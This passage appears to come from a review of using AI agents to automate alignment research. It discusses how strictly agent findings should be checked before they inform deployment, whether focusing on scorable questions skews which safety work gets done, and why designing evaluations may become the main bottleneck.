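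The disagreement is largely about what happens after a mistake. In most fields, later experiments expose false results, so weak checks waste time but rarely cause lasting harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this correction may come too late in safety research, because a false assurance could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This supports stricter checks for results that inform riskier decisions. Researchers can reasonably use an agent's open-ended study to decide what to investigate next, even if nobody should release a model based on it.

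Restricting agents to scorable questions could also distort what gets studied. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for a team at AISI, suggests that safety research may be harder to automate because it may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe. If so, capabilities research could speed up while safety research lagged behind. Within safety research, work on scorable questions could likewise outpace the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, which leaves their agents nothing to optimize.

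Wen and colleagues expect the opposite effect, with agents taking over well-specified problems and freeing people to work on vaguer ones. Whether this happens depends on how laboratories use the time saved. A laboratory that judges its teams by the number of confirmed gains will tend to put people and computers where pipelines already exist. It could instead reserve some of both for open questions, including how to find good measures for them. Wen and colleagues think that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck.
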